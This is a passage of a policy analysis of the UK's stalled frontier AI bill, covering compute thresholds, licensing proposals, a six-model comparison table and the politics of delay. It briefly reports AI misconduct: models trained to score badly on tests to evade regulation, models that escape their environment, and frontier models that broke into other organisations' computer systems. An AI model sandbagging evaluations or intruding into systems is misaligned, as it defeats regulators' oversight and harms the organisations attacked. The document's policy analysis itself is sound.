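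In June 2025 the *Guardian* reported that the bill would come in the next session of Parliament and would cover copyright as well as safety. Tech Monitor's summary of the article attributes the timetable to Kyle and the possible date of the next King's Speech, May 2026, to unnamed sources. It adds that Labour had first planned a narrow bill soon after taking office, which would have required companies to submit large language models such as ChatGPT for evaluation. The press also linked the delay to the government's wish to align with the Trump administration. Politicians came to call the larger project "comprehensive" AI legislation.

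Until then, ministers had handled copyright separately. Their January response dealt with it under the next recommendation, number 24, on the rules for copying protected works for computer analysis, and they had already launched a separate consultation on it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* recounts how copyright dominated the last stages of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, when the Commons and the Lords sent the text back and forth.

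A frontier test suits duties that exist because a model is unusually capable, such as checking whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. It does not suit copyright, because a songwriter whose work a developer has copied has the same complaint however capable the resulting model is.

Training compute can be estimated from a model's design as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If two developers train on the same 3.3 trillion tokens, each has used text equal in length to 33 million books, assuming an ordinary book is about 100,000 tokens long.

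- With 3.8 billion parameters, the smaller model takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.
- With a trillion parameters, the larger model takes 6 × 10^12 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The larger model used more than 260 times as much compute, although both developers copied exactly the same works. A copyright duty that applied only above 10^25 FLOP would bind only one of them. Parliament could lower the threshold far enough to cover both, but if the safety duties used the same threshold, many small developers would have to follow rules meant for a handful of companies.

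Other harms need different tests. The manifesto's ban on sexually explicit deepfakes concerned an act that a person can commit with a small image generator, which is not frontier AI. The government's fictional 2024 case of bias in recruitment involved an accountancy firm, a supplier and a foreign model developer. A law on such bias would have to set out what each of them owed to the rejected candidate, which has little to do with the training compute of the underlying model.

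A comprehensive bill could still include a compute threshold, but Parliament would have to give each part its own scope, with a frontier test for the safety duties and a rule about copying for the copyright part. The EU's AI Act, which Bird & Bird described as far broader than Labour's plan, has a similar structure, and its 10^25 threshold identifies only the models with systemic risk. Widening the bill would therefore have made the frontier test a smaller part of it and tied the test's progress to unrelated disputes, but the test would have been no harder to write.

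There is still a reasonable case for the wider bill. Most people are more likely to encounter AI through a recruitment tool or a fake image than through a model that can attack computer networks, and a law for a handful of developers would do little for them directly. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill to deal with threats to human rights, which arise from many kinds of system. But if one bill covers all these subjects, the government has to settle every one of them, or drop some, before any part can pass. Kyle's remark about the Christmas tree suggests he recognised this in 2024.

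### The 2026 King's Speech without an AI bill

The wider bill was in doubt too by early December 2025, when Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as technology secretary, all but confirmed that it was unlikely to appear. According to *Politico* reporting summarised in the *December AI policy update* (2025) from the public relations magazine *Influence*, ministers hoped instead to deal with AI harms through the Online Safety Act, which regulates online services, and with AI-generated child sexual abuse material through an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. AISI would continue its work.

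Ministers had therefore used other laws to address some of the harms that a comprehensive bill might have covered, but no law imposed binding duties on frontier developers, the original subject. The two laws needed no test for frontier AI, because one applies to services and the other to criminal conduct.

The King opened the next session on 13 May 2026. *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, lists no AI bill. Neither the speech nor Starmer's introduction mentions AI, although both did two years earlier.

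The background notes do mention AI, under the Regulating for Growth Bill. The bill would give a stronger legal duty to consider economic growth to a list of regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency. It would let ministers give each one "strategic steers" on what growth means in its field. It would also create powers to set up sandboxes, supervised trials in which the government temporarily relaxes or suspends rules so that a company can test a product in real conditions. If a trial succeeds, ministers could quickly make the rule change permanent.

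The government was exploring sandboxes for AI products that span several industries, and named AI medical devices as another possible case. Trials would have safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights, and the government insisted that the bill was "not about deregulation". It argued that British rules were too slow for modern technology, and reported that nearly a third of British AI start-up leaders were considering moving abroad because of complex regulation and a shortage of capital.

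In 2024 Labour proposed new obligations for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The Regulating for Growth Bill would instead let ministers lift existing obligations from companies of any size that want to try out a product. It is no substitute for the 2024 promise, and it would not require developers to test models or report training runs. The government could have introduced both bills, since a firm testing a diagnostic tool in a hospital and a laboratory training a frontier model raise different problems, but it introduced only this one.

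### What Kanishka Narayan has said about legislating

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Prime Minister on 20 July 2026. He removed Kendall and made Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister for AI since September 2025, the first AI minister to attend Cabinet. He also dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been due to run the consultation. According to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, most of it merged into the business department, while responsibility for online harms went to the culture department. A comprehensive bill covering frontier safety and online harms would now probably need two departments to agree.

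Narayan told Reuters in August that ministers would consider regulation if the present arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He wanted effective safety outcomes but did not commit to a particular way of achieving them. He also pointed out that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, access that no other country outside the United States had.

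This is close to the Conservative government's position in February 2024, which also kept legislation in reserve. Labour had campaigned against that position and promised binding rules outright. Two years later its AI minister was again treating them as a fallback if cooperation failed.

Narayan went a little further in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Narayan promised that the government would use all its powers against such threats and "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He said the government would look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, by then in the House of Lords, to deal with serious AI incidents.

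He also told developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). Sixteen companies had already made a very similar promise at Seoul in 2024. The minister could only request this, because no statute allowed him to order it.

Nuala Polo, who leads British policy work at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Her criticism is fair about the bill promised in 2024, because Narayan had not revived the phrase about a handful of companies or otherwise described the developers a law would cover.

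Polo also noticed that a duty to report incidents might fall only on the operators of essential services, as the victims of an attack, and not on AI companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* pointed out that a reporting regime would depend on which organisations it covered and on what counted as "frontier". If the duty fell only on operators, ministers could leave frontier AI undefined, since a hospital or an electricity company would be covered because of the service it provides.

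## Proposals to put a compute threshold in the bill

In January 2025 ministers promised to consult on how a frontier AI bill would identify the most powerful models, but they never published any options. Researchers and campaigners proposed their own. One group wanted licences for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and another suggested rules starting at 10^26 FLOP. Two papers by groups of experts discussed which developers the bill should cover but did not recommend a compute threshold.

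### ControlAI's licensing plan

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated paper probably from early 2025, proposes the heaviest duties. ControlAI is a campaign group that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. It wants ministers to turn AISI into a regulator that issues licences for training, computing facilities and applications.

A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP. To get one, it would have to present detailed plans for limiting risks, in line with the promises companies made at Seoul. The plans would include procedures for shutting down a system whose risks were unacceptable.

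ControlAI's threshold is the same as the EU's, 10^25 FLOP, but its legal effect is much stronger. The EU requires a developer above the threshold to notify the Commission, whereas under ControlAI's plan the developer could not go ahead without permission. The plan also has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal procedure, so an error in the estimate would matter more. For example, a developer might plan a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which needs no licence, and decide halfway through to train for 50% longer. The total would become 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to stop and apply for a licence or break the law.

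Under ControlAI's proposal, cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence if they operated above 10^17 FLOP per second. They would have to track their hardware and carry out know-your-customer checks, as banks do, to verify who their customers are. ControlAI wants to stop developers from using large amounts of computing power outside the licensing system.

This second threshold is very low. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, the speed the Commission assumes, so 100 chips would reach it. Biden's reporting duty for computing clusters started at 10^20, a thousand times higher. At 35% utilisation, 100 chips would take about nine years to perform 10^25 operations, so many facilities would need a compute licence even though they are too small to train a licensed model. A low threshold makes some sense if the worry is that a developer will spread one training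 run over many small sites. But the rule would also cover university clusters and ordinary hosting companies, well beyond the handful of companies that Labour's manifesto proposed to regulate.

Companies that wanted to build products on a licensed model would also have to apply for an application licence. The regulator would grant it automatically if the product did not significantly increase what the model could do. Someone would still have to judge whether an increase was significant, and compute is little help with that because a developer can add new abilities to a finished model with very little extra training.

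ControlAI wanted licensing thresholds for both compute and "general intelligence benchmarks", but gave no benchmark or score. It also proposed four prohibitions that would apply even to models below the thresholds. Developers could not build systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environment, or improve other AI systems. Nor could they build a system without a robust safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. ControlAI's later draft, the *UK ASI Security Bill*, defines dangerous capabilities in detail.

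An AI Security Board would set the key thresholds, so Parliament would not need to pass a new Act each time the figure of 10^25 became outdated. The board could also order developers to shut down models. However, its appointed experts would decide which companies need permission to operate, and elected politicians usually want some control over such decisions.

### The Oxford and Tony Blair Institute papers

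In late 2024 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, convened experts to discuss how British law could affect foreign developers. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions. The paper suggests a clause that would apply the law to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. Its executive summary does not recommend a compute threshold or give a figure for one.

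That clause concerns how far British law applies abroad. Most frontier developers are foreign, and Caputo and colleagues wanted ministers to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, but to keep a power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. The clause would not separate frontier models from other AI, since a small image generator can also have substantial and foreseeable harmful effects. A bill could include it and still need a compute threshold or a capability criterion to identify which models must be tested.

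Compute might be relevant to such a case anyway, because a court would have to decide what harm the developer could have foreseen. Pistillo and colleagues argue that training compute could serve as evidence of foreseeability, since models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A company that had used 10^26 FLOP to train a model would find it harder to claim that the model's abilities were a surprise.

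The Oxford group treated developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, differently. Harm from such a model is often difficult to trace back to the company that released it. Caputo and colleagues proposed offering these developers free evaluations and safety certification to give them a reason to take part. Developers that volunteer for testing do not need to know whether they are above a threshold, but the offer will not attract those with something to hide.

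*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* is a joint position paper published by the Tony Blair Institute in September 2024. Contributors included staff of Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, though the institute notes that contributing did not mean endorsing every point. The paper called compute thresholds "an imperfect proxy for risk", but noted that compute is measurable and correlates with a broad range of capabilities. It also considered the $100 million cost condition in California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have spared start-ups and academics, but warned that training costs may fall and that a developer could build a small model specifically to do harm.

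The Tony Blair Institute concluded that "dynamic composite thresholds", which combine several imperfect proxies such as compute and training cost and change over time, would probably be necessary. Because it had not settled how to define or update them, it thought it premature to put thresholds in the Act itself. It wanted government departments, regulators and technical bodies to decide the details after extensive consultation with experts. Its model was the law on automated vehicles, in which Parliament stated clear aims and left the implementation flexible.

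Whether the law covers a model can depend on how it combines the proxies. With thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP for $80 million would be exempt if the law required both conditions, as the Californian bill did, but covered if either were enough. The institute wanted low-resource developers to be exempt at first, which favours requiring both. It also worried about small, harmful models, which favours requiring only one, though that rule would still miss a model below both thresholds. Combining these two proxies cannot satisfy both concerns, so the regulator would also need some way to assess capabilities.

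### A proposal for 10^26

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) suggested a numerical compute threshold in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which researches AI policy. They called it "one promising possibility" to base requirements on training compute, with stricter duties for larger models. They thought compute was probably the simplest measure and noted that it would fit with the European and American approaches, although Trump had revoked the American compute threshold six months earlier.

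As an example, Ritchie and colleagues proposed covering any system above 10^26 FLOP, which they described as more compute than any released model had used. That description went out of date the same month, July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

They also offered a looser version, under which the law would cover any model within a factor of ten of the highest-compute model at the time. When GPT-4 led with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would have been 2.1 × 10^24. After Grok 4's release, it would have been 5 × 10^25, and GPT-4 would have fallen below it.

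A relative threshold of this kind adjusts itself, so ministers would not have to keep passing regulations to update it. But, as with the Bletchley definition, one company's enormous training run could release its rivals from their duties. The regulator would also have to know the training compute of the largest model in the world, which its developer may keep secret. Comparing compute figures would still be much easier than deciding whether one model matches another in ability.

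Under this proposal, developers would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft, and give relevant information to regulators, users and companies that build on the models. Ritchie and colleagues wanted the law to state these as principles and leave the methods to the companies. They expected that regulators would need to adjust the compute threshold and add other criteria, such as the type of training data, the number of users or the presence of dangerous capabilities.

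A low threshold is easier to justify when the duties are light. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) lists measures that governments could tie to compute, from reports on data centre use to risk assessments and advance approval. A company with a modest model could easily send in a report, but having to wait for approval might delay it by months. Pistillo and colleagues describe a tiered American proposal in which developers would register and benchmark lower-compute models but need a permit before training higher-compute ones.

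### Arguments for a compute threshold

A regulator can know a model's training compute before training ends, which is why the government kept compute as a proxy in its 2024 response despite its doubts. Compute is also a single number that means the same on any hardware, so engineers with the same records should get similar answers. Red teams may reasonably disagree about the same model, and the difference could determine whether the law applies.

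A developer cannot cut its compute to avoid the law without making its model worse, unless it finds a better method. Large amounts of compute are also fairly hard to hide, and cloud companies already record how many chip-hours each customer uses. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies use these records to monitor customers continuously, and check the identity of anyone approaching the threshold before they crossed it.

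Cloud records are less useful for checking the largest developers. Google and Meta, for example, run their own data centres, so no outside cloud provider bills them for using the chips. The Tony Blair Institute also points out that most AI development happens outside the United Kingdom. A British regulator would often have to trust the developer's own report or ask a foreign government to check it. The United States, whose help it would need most, no longer has a compute-based reporting duty.

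Some developers might also look for loopholes. Pistillo and colleagues discuss a developer that trains several models just below the threshold and combines their outputs, or one that divides a training run among several providers. A regulator could respond by monitoring runs somewhat below the threshold, and the law could require adding up the compute of models that a developer designed to work together. These measures would make evasion harder, though probably not impossible for a company with good legal advice.

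A high compute threshold spares small firms and universities, which cannot afford to train models that reach it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, and researchers estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra cost between $70 million and $290 million. Pistillo and colleagues contrast a high threshold with a lower one of 10^23 FLOP, which only two models had passed in 2017 but more than 200 had passed by mid-2024.

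This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. If $100 million bought GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, a run of 10^25 cost roughly $48 million. The government reported that year that the price of compute was falling by about 30% annually, and at that rate the same run would cost about $16 million in 2026. That is still far more than most start-ups could pay, but many medium-sized technology companies could afford it. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. Some developers had trained several of them, but ControlAI's training licence would have applied to every run.

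### Objections and possible replies

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss models as capable as those it once covered. Pistillo and colleagues discuss a proposal to count "effective compute", which adjusts for this progress much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If better algorithms halve the necessary compute every year, a threshold of 10^25 effective FLOP, measured against 2023 algorithms, would correspond to 1.25 × 10^24 actual FLOP in 2026. However, researchers have no agreed way to calculate effective compute. They would first have to choose a measure of performance, which would revive the disputes over benchmarks that a compute threshold was supposed to avoid.

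Better algorithms are less of a problem for a compute threshold if the law targets only the frontier. The richest developers can use those algorithms too and combine them with the most compute, so their models should generally stay ahead. But the threshold would fail if ministers wanted to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because smaller developers would eventually reach that ability below the threshold.

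Improvements after the main training run cause a similar problem. Pistillo and colleagues report that current techniques, such as better prompts and tools, can improve a model as much as a five- to thirtyfold increase in training compute would. They suggest a safety buffer, meaning a lower threshold for at least some duties. To cover every model that might come to perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, a regulator would have to set the threshold between 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would bring in models from many more developers, and most of those models would never receive such improvements.

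A more basic objection is that a count of training compute leaves out the growing use of computation after release. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and often give better answers when the developer or user pays for more computation on each question. Caputo expected the British bill within weeks and thought its trigger might either resemble the European and American thresholds or "point toward a new way to cover models".

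Caputo also cited reports that leading companies were gaining less from larger pre-training runs, partly because good training text was running out. If that continued, many companies could catch up with the leaders and compete in other ways, and a regulator that had planned to watch a handful of developers would struggle to keep track of them all. Later evidence is mixed. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, because OpenAI was getting more from additional training in reasoning than from a larger pre-training run. However, Grok 4 used more than twenty times as much as GPT-4, so at least one developer still considered scaling up worthwhile.

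Regulators can meet part of this objection by counting more of the compute that developers use. The European Commission's guidelines, which appeared after Caputo's essay, include the compute that a developer uses to generate private training examples, and reasoning training relies heavily on such examples. The total still excludes the compute used to answer users. Including it would be odd, because a model's classification would then depend on how many customers it had. Egan and Heim left open how to treat this compute. Ritchie and colleagues accepted that reasoning models might require regulators to focus more on what a model can do.

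Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer uses a trillion-parameter model to write a trillion tokens of training text, then trains a 37-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including that text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, while training takes about six.

- Generating the text takes 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP.
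- Training the small model takes 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- The total is about 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half the European threshold.

The European count leaves out the compute that went into the parent model, even if it was fifty times the threshold. A British law could instead cover any model that a developer distils from a covered one. This would work well within one company, because the regulator could use its tests of the parent to judge what the small model might be able to do, but it would work badly if a rival company had collected the parent's answers through an ordinary customer account and denied doing so. Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, but only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, almost six times the total in this example.

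Specialised models need little compute to train. Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models, but only for those trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Pistillo and colleagues note that a developer could train a model on every known protein sequence, add enough other text to make biology a minority of the data, and stay outside the rule as long as it used less than 10^26 FLOP. It is also difficult for a regulator to verify what a model was trained on.

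The last objection is that a threshold written into the Act could be obsolete soon after it came into force, and only another Act could change it. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the compute used for the most capable models grew by a factor of 786 million between 2010 and May 2024, or about fourfold a year. At that rate, leading developers would pass a threshold set at ten times the compute of their current training runs in less than two years, which is about as long as Parliament may take to plan and pass a bill.

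Secondary legislation is the obvious way to set the threshold, and the Tony Blair Institute recommended delegating the decision. Ministers could then change the threshold within months, but they would have to decide whether to raise or lower it, which the 2024 response had left open. Companies just above the threshold would have good reason to lobby for an increase, and Parliament could only accept or reject ministers' proposals. Peers often object to giving ministers the power to amend an Act by regulations, known as a Henry VIII power, so a bill that left the whole definition to ministers might be hard to get through the Lords.

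Parliament could limit this discretion by stating the threshold's purpose in the Act and requiring ministers to consult AISI and publish their reasons. It could also fix a date for each review. Regular reviews would keep the figure from being forgotten, though they would not make it correct. Pistillo and colleagues cite a study which found that American federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear deadline, such as "at least every X years".

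### Compute as a first filter

Many supporters of compute thresholds accept most of these objections and give the threshold a smaller role. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes using compute only as an initial filter. A developer above the threshold would have to carry out an extensive risk assessment, which would determine whether it has further duties.

A compute threshold that only triggers an assessment works well for models that are large but harmless. If the threshold is too low, the developer of such a model pays for one assessment and then has no further duties. But the threshold misses dangerous models below it, since nobody assesses them. To cover those, the law needs a second route, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model with equivalent capabilities, or a lower threshold for a particular field like biology.

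If coverage depended on capability tests instead of compute, somebody would have to decide which of many thousands of models to test, and thorough red-teaming is slow and expensive, especially for small organisations. Pistillo and colleagues add that a developer could train its model to do badly on known tests to avoid coverage. A developer would gain less from this under a compute filter, because a low score would not excuse it from the assessment. The regulator could also insist on access to the model and on independent evaluators.

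### Six models under four tests

Different tests give different results when applied to real models. The comparison below applies four tests to each model as if a British law had been in force when its developer released it: a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a capability criterion and a company-based criterion.

To meet the law's capability criterion, a model must give experts meaningful help in creating a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. This is OpenAI's former definition of "Medium" risk in that field. Ritchie and colleagues cite studies in which models at GPT-4's level helped laypeople slightly but did not help experts, and they report that OpenAI rated its later reasoning models o1 and o3 as Medium.

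The law's company-based criterion covers a developer whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's 2025 frontier AI law combines the same revenue figure with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations to identify the large developers with the heaviest duties.

The compute figures are estimates of varying quality. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Caputo reports that leading models are trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its reasoning training added comparatively little. OpenAI has not published figures for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. A common assumption is that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as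 much compute as GPT-4, which would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Model and release date | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Capability criterion met? | Revenue criterion met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Over 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No | Possibly | Probably not |
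| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | About 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Only if X counts |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Almost certainly | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

The threshold of 10^25 covers five of the six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, although these two most likely do not meet the capability criterion. Under ControlAI's plan, OpenAI, Meta and xAI would have needed a licence for each of the five. If compute had been used as a first filter, the developers of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 would have had to assess the risks and could then have avoided the heavier duties.

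At 10^26 FLOP the group is closer to a handful, but it might not include GPT-5. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 with, say, 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the law would cover GPT-4.5 and exempt the more capable model that replaced it. The looser version of the proposal by Ritchie and colleagues would avoid this, because with Grok 4 as the largest model the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, below GPT-5's assumed compute.

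The capability results are the least certain, because developers used different tests and scales. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 as Medium and applied stricter safeguards to GPT-5. Grok 4 came out after o3 and competed with it on many benchmarks, so it probably meets the criterion, but xAI did not use OpenAI's scale. DeepSeek-R1 performed close to o1 in mathematics and programming, but that is weak evidence about its knowledge of pathogens. A regulator would have had to run its own evaluation to settle the "possibly" cases.

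The revenue criterion gives the strangest result for GPT-4, the most advanced model in the world when OpenAI released it. OpenAI would have been exempt because, according to press reports, its 2022 revenue was only tens of millions of dollars. Meta would have been covered because of its advertising business. xAI had little revenue of its own in 2024, but in March 2025 it merged with the social network X, whose revenue was in the billions. Whether xAI was covered in July 2025 would have depended on how the law treated companies that had joined the group since the end of the previous year. A test based on research spending would have identified OpenAI better in 2023, since the company was already spending heavily on training.

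DeepSeek-R1 is the only model below both compute thresholds, and its developer probably would not have met the revenue criterion either. A regulator with the power to designate models could have brought it within the law, but only after noticing and testing it. By then designation would have had little effect, because DeepSeek published the model's weights on the day of release, and anyone who had downloaded them could keep using and modifying the model.

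## Delay and alignment with the United States

In January 2025, ministers promised a consultation meant to settle how a British law would identify the most powerful models. Within weeks, newspapers reported that ministers had delayed the bill while Donald Trump's new administration worked out its AI policy. Ministers did not give Parliament that reason when members asked about the bill in 2025, but they said several times that British rules had to fit with those of other countries. That is difficult for a compute threshold, because Trump had revoked the federal figure of 10^26 FLOP on his first day in office, which left no federal threshold for Britain to match.

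### The reports of February 2025

Many people had expected the bill before Christmas 2024. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that it would not appear until at least the summer. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* puts the number of sources at three and reports that ministers were reluctant to discourage American technology firms from investing. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, fear of a backlash from the new US administration had delayed the bill repeatedly. *UK government expected to delay AI Bill to align with the US*, a note from the law firm Lewis Silkin in early March 2025, gives the new date as summer 2025 "(if at all)".

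These accounts seem to rely largely on the *Guardian*'s article, so together they are little stronger as evidence than the article alone. They also mix two motives. If ministers were waiting to see what the US government would do, they would have reason to delay only until it decided, whereas a fear of losing American investment would remain a reason to hesitate every year.

The most direct question on the record came on 11 February, about two weeks before the reports, when Jon Pearce, a Labour member of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the science minister, Lord Vallance, whether Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order had affected the drafting. The committee's transcript, *Work of the Science Minister* (2025), records Vallance's reply that "there is no Bill at the moment", only a series of discussions about what it might look like. He may have meant only that no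 bill was before Parliament, and he did not say whether American policy had influenced the discussions. Still, his answer suggests that officials had made little progress on a text three months after Kyle publicly outlined the bill.

Vallance also told the committee that the government remained committed to the bill, that it would cover only frontier models, and that he could give no timetable. He said DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose reasoning model had come out in January, had shown that "more than a handful of companies" would create large language models. This is compatible with Labour's promise of rules for a handful of companies if only a few build the most powerful models, but drafters could no longer assume that covering a short list of American firms would be enough.

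Later that year ministers became steadily less definite. On 29 April Vallance promised a consultation "later this year" (Hansard, 2025). He said the legislation would look at artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and at new, cutting-edge systems. A threshold for models that do not exist yet would be hard to express in FLOP, since nobody knows how much computation their training will take.

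On 21 July he was still preparing the consultation, and told peers that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this". Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records that by 17 November a minister in the Lords could not confirm the timing of any bill, and promised only to keep Parliament informed about "any consultations". Ministers said they were going slowly because the subject was difficult.

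### Paris, a new name and a technology agreement

Three other decisions from 2025 often appear beside the delay as signs that Britain was following Washington.

On the day of Vallance's evidence, Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed it and pledged to make AI open, inclusive and ethical. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes the government's explanation that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans, saying the decision was about "our own national interest".

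The stated reasons partly support the denial. JD Vance, the American vice-president, had told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, whereas Britain complained that the statement did too little on security. Britain also signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. But the government never explained its objection in much detail. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to see what in the statement ministers disagreed with. In April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked which words they had wanted to remove, and Vallance offered to write to her. Twycross (2025), a letter from a culture minister to another peer in July, repeats the February explanation almost word for word.

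Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and rules out work on bias and freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. In a letter to the select committee's chair, Kyle (2025) said the new name brought the institute into line with public expectations. He also mentioned that danger might come from the models themselves, not only from people who misuse them.

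Birtwistle connected the new name with the Paris refusal. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes him as saying that the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". This was an outsider's interpretation, and Kyle gave no sign that he was thinking of the United States.

The change is relevant to who a law would cover. In 2024 the Conservative government cited a biased recruitment tool to argue for duties on model developers. A year later the body most likely to test those developers' models no longer dealt with bias. Its remaining subjects, such as weapons and hacking, suit a frontier test better because the model's ability matters a great deal in them. Kyle also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which includes models from companies that had not signed agreements with it.

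The United Kingdom and the United States signed the technology agreement on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the two governments say they intend to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". They also plan for AISI to work more closely with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), including through staff exchanges and shared methods for measuring what models can do. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) describes this partnership as strengthened and "refocused".

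The memorandum has no legal force, and either side can withdraw from it. It mentions compute only as a resource to share with researchers, and it does not mention a frontier AI law or a threshold. Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* suggested that the memorandum could shape how British regulation developed. This is plausible, though the phrase about policy frameworks is vague enough that a government could introduce a modest reporting duty and claim to have kept to it. The two governments also made the memorandum's start depend on progress with a wider trade agreement, so a dispute over tariffs could delay cooperation on AI.

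### What ministers confirmed about alignment

Ministers said they wanted rules compatible with those of other countries. Vallance told the committee in February that it would be "pretty pointless" for one country to end up with completely bespoke regulation. He expected countries to diverge at first, then harmonise quite quickly so that companies could sell internationally. On 21 July he told peers that AI law was a global issue that Britain had to deal with alongside the United States and the EU (Hansard, 2025). Baroness Twycross wrote three days later that legislation "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security".

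Ministers confirmed that coordination with Washington was one consideration in designing the law. They did not confirm that they had held the bill back for Trump, and they denied an American motive in Paris. The claim that American pressure was the main cause of the delay rests on the unnamed sources and the timing. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the select committee, asked whether the missing bill was a response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*.

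There are other explanations for the delay. By June 2025 ministers were planning to include copyright in the bill, which would have slowed it under any American president. The unnamed sources also described the government as nervous about Washington, so it could have postponed the bill without being asked to.

### What alignment would mean for a threshold

If Kyle had introduced his bill in December 2024 with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to match the United States, the match would have lasted only weeks, until Trump revoked Biden's order. Developers would have had to report to the UK government under a threshold that the United States had just abandoned, and ministers would have had to defend it during a difficult start with a new president. This is a fair argument for the first few months of delay, but it weakens with time because a government can always expect American policy to change again.

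Alignment could also mean several things, and each leads to a different test.

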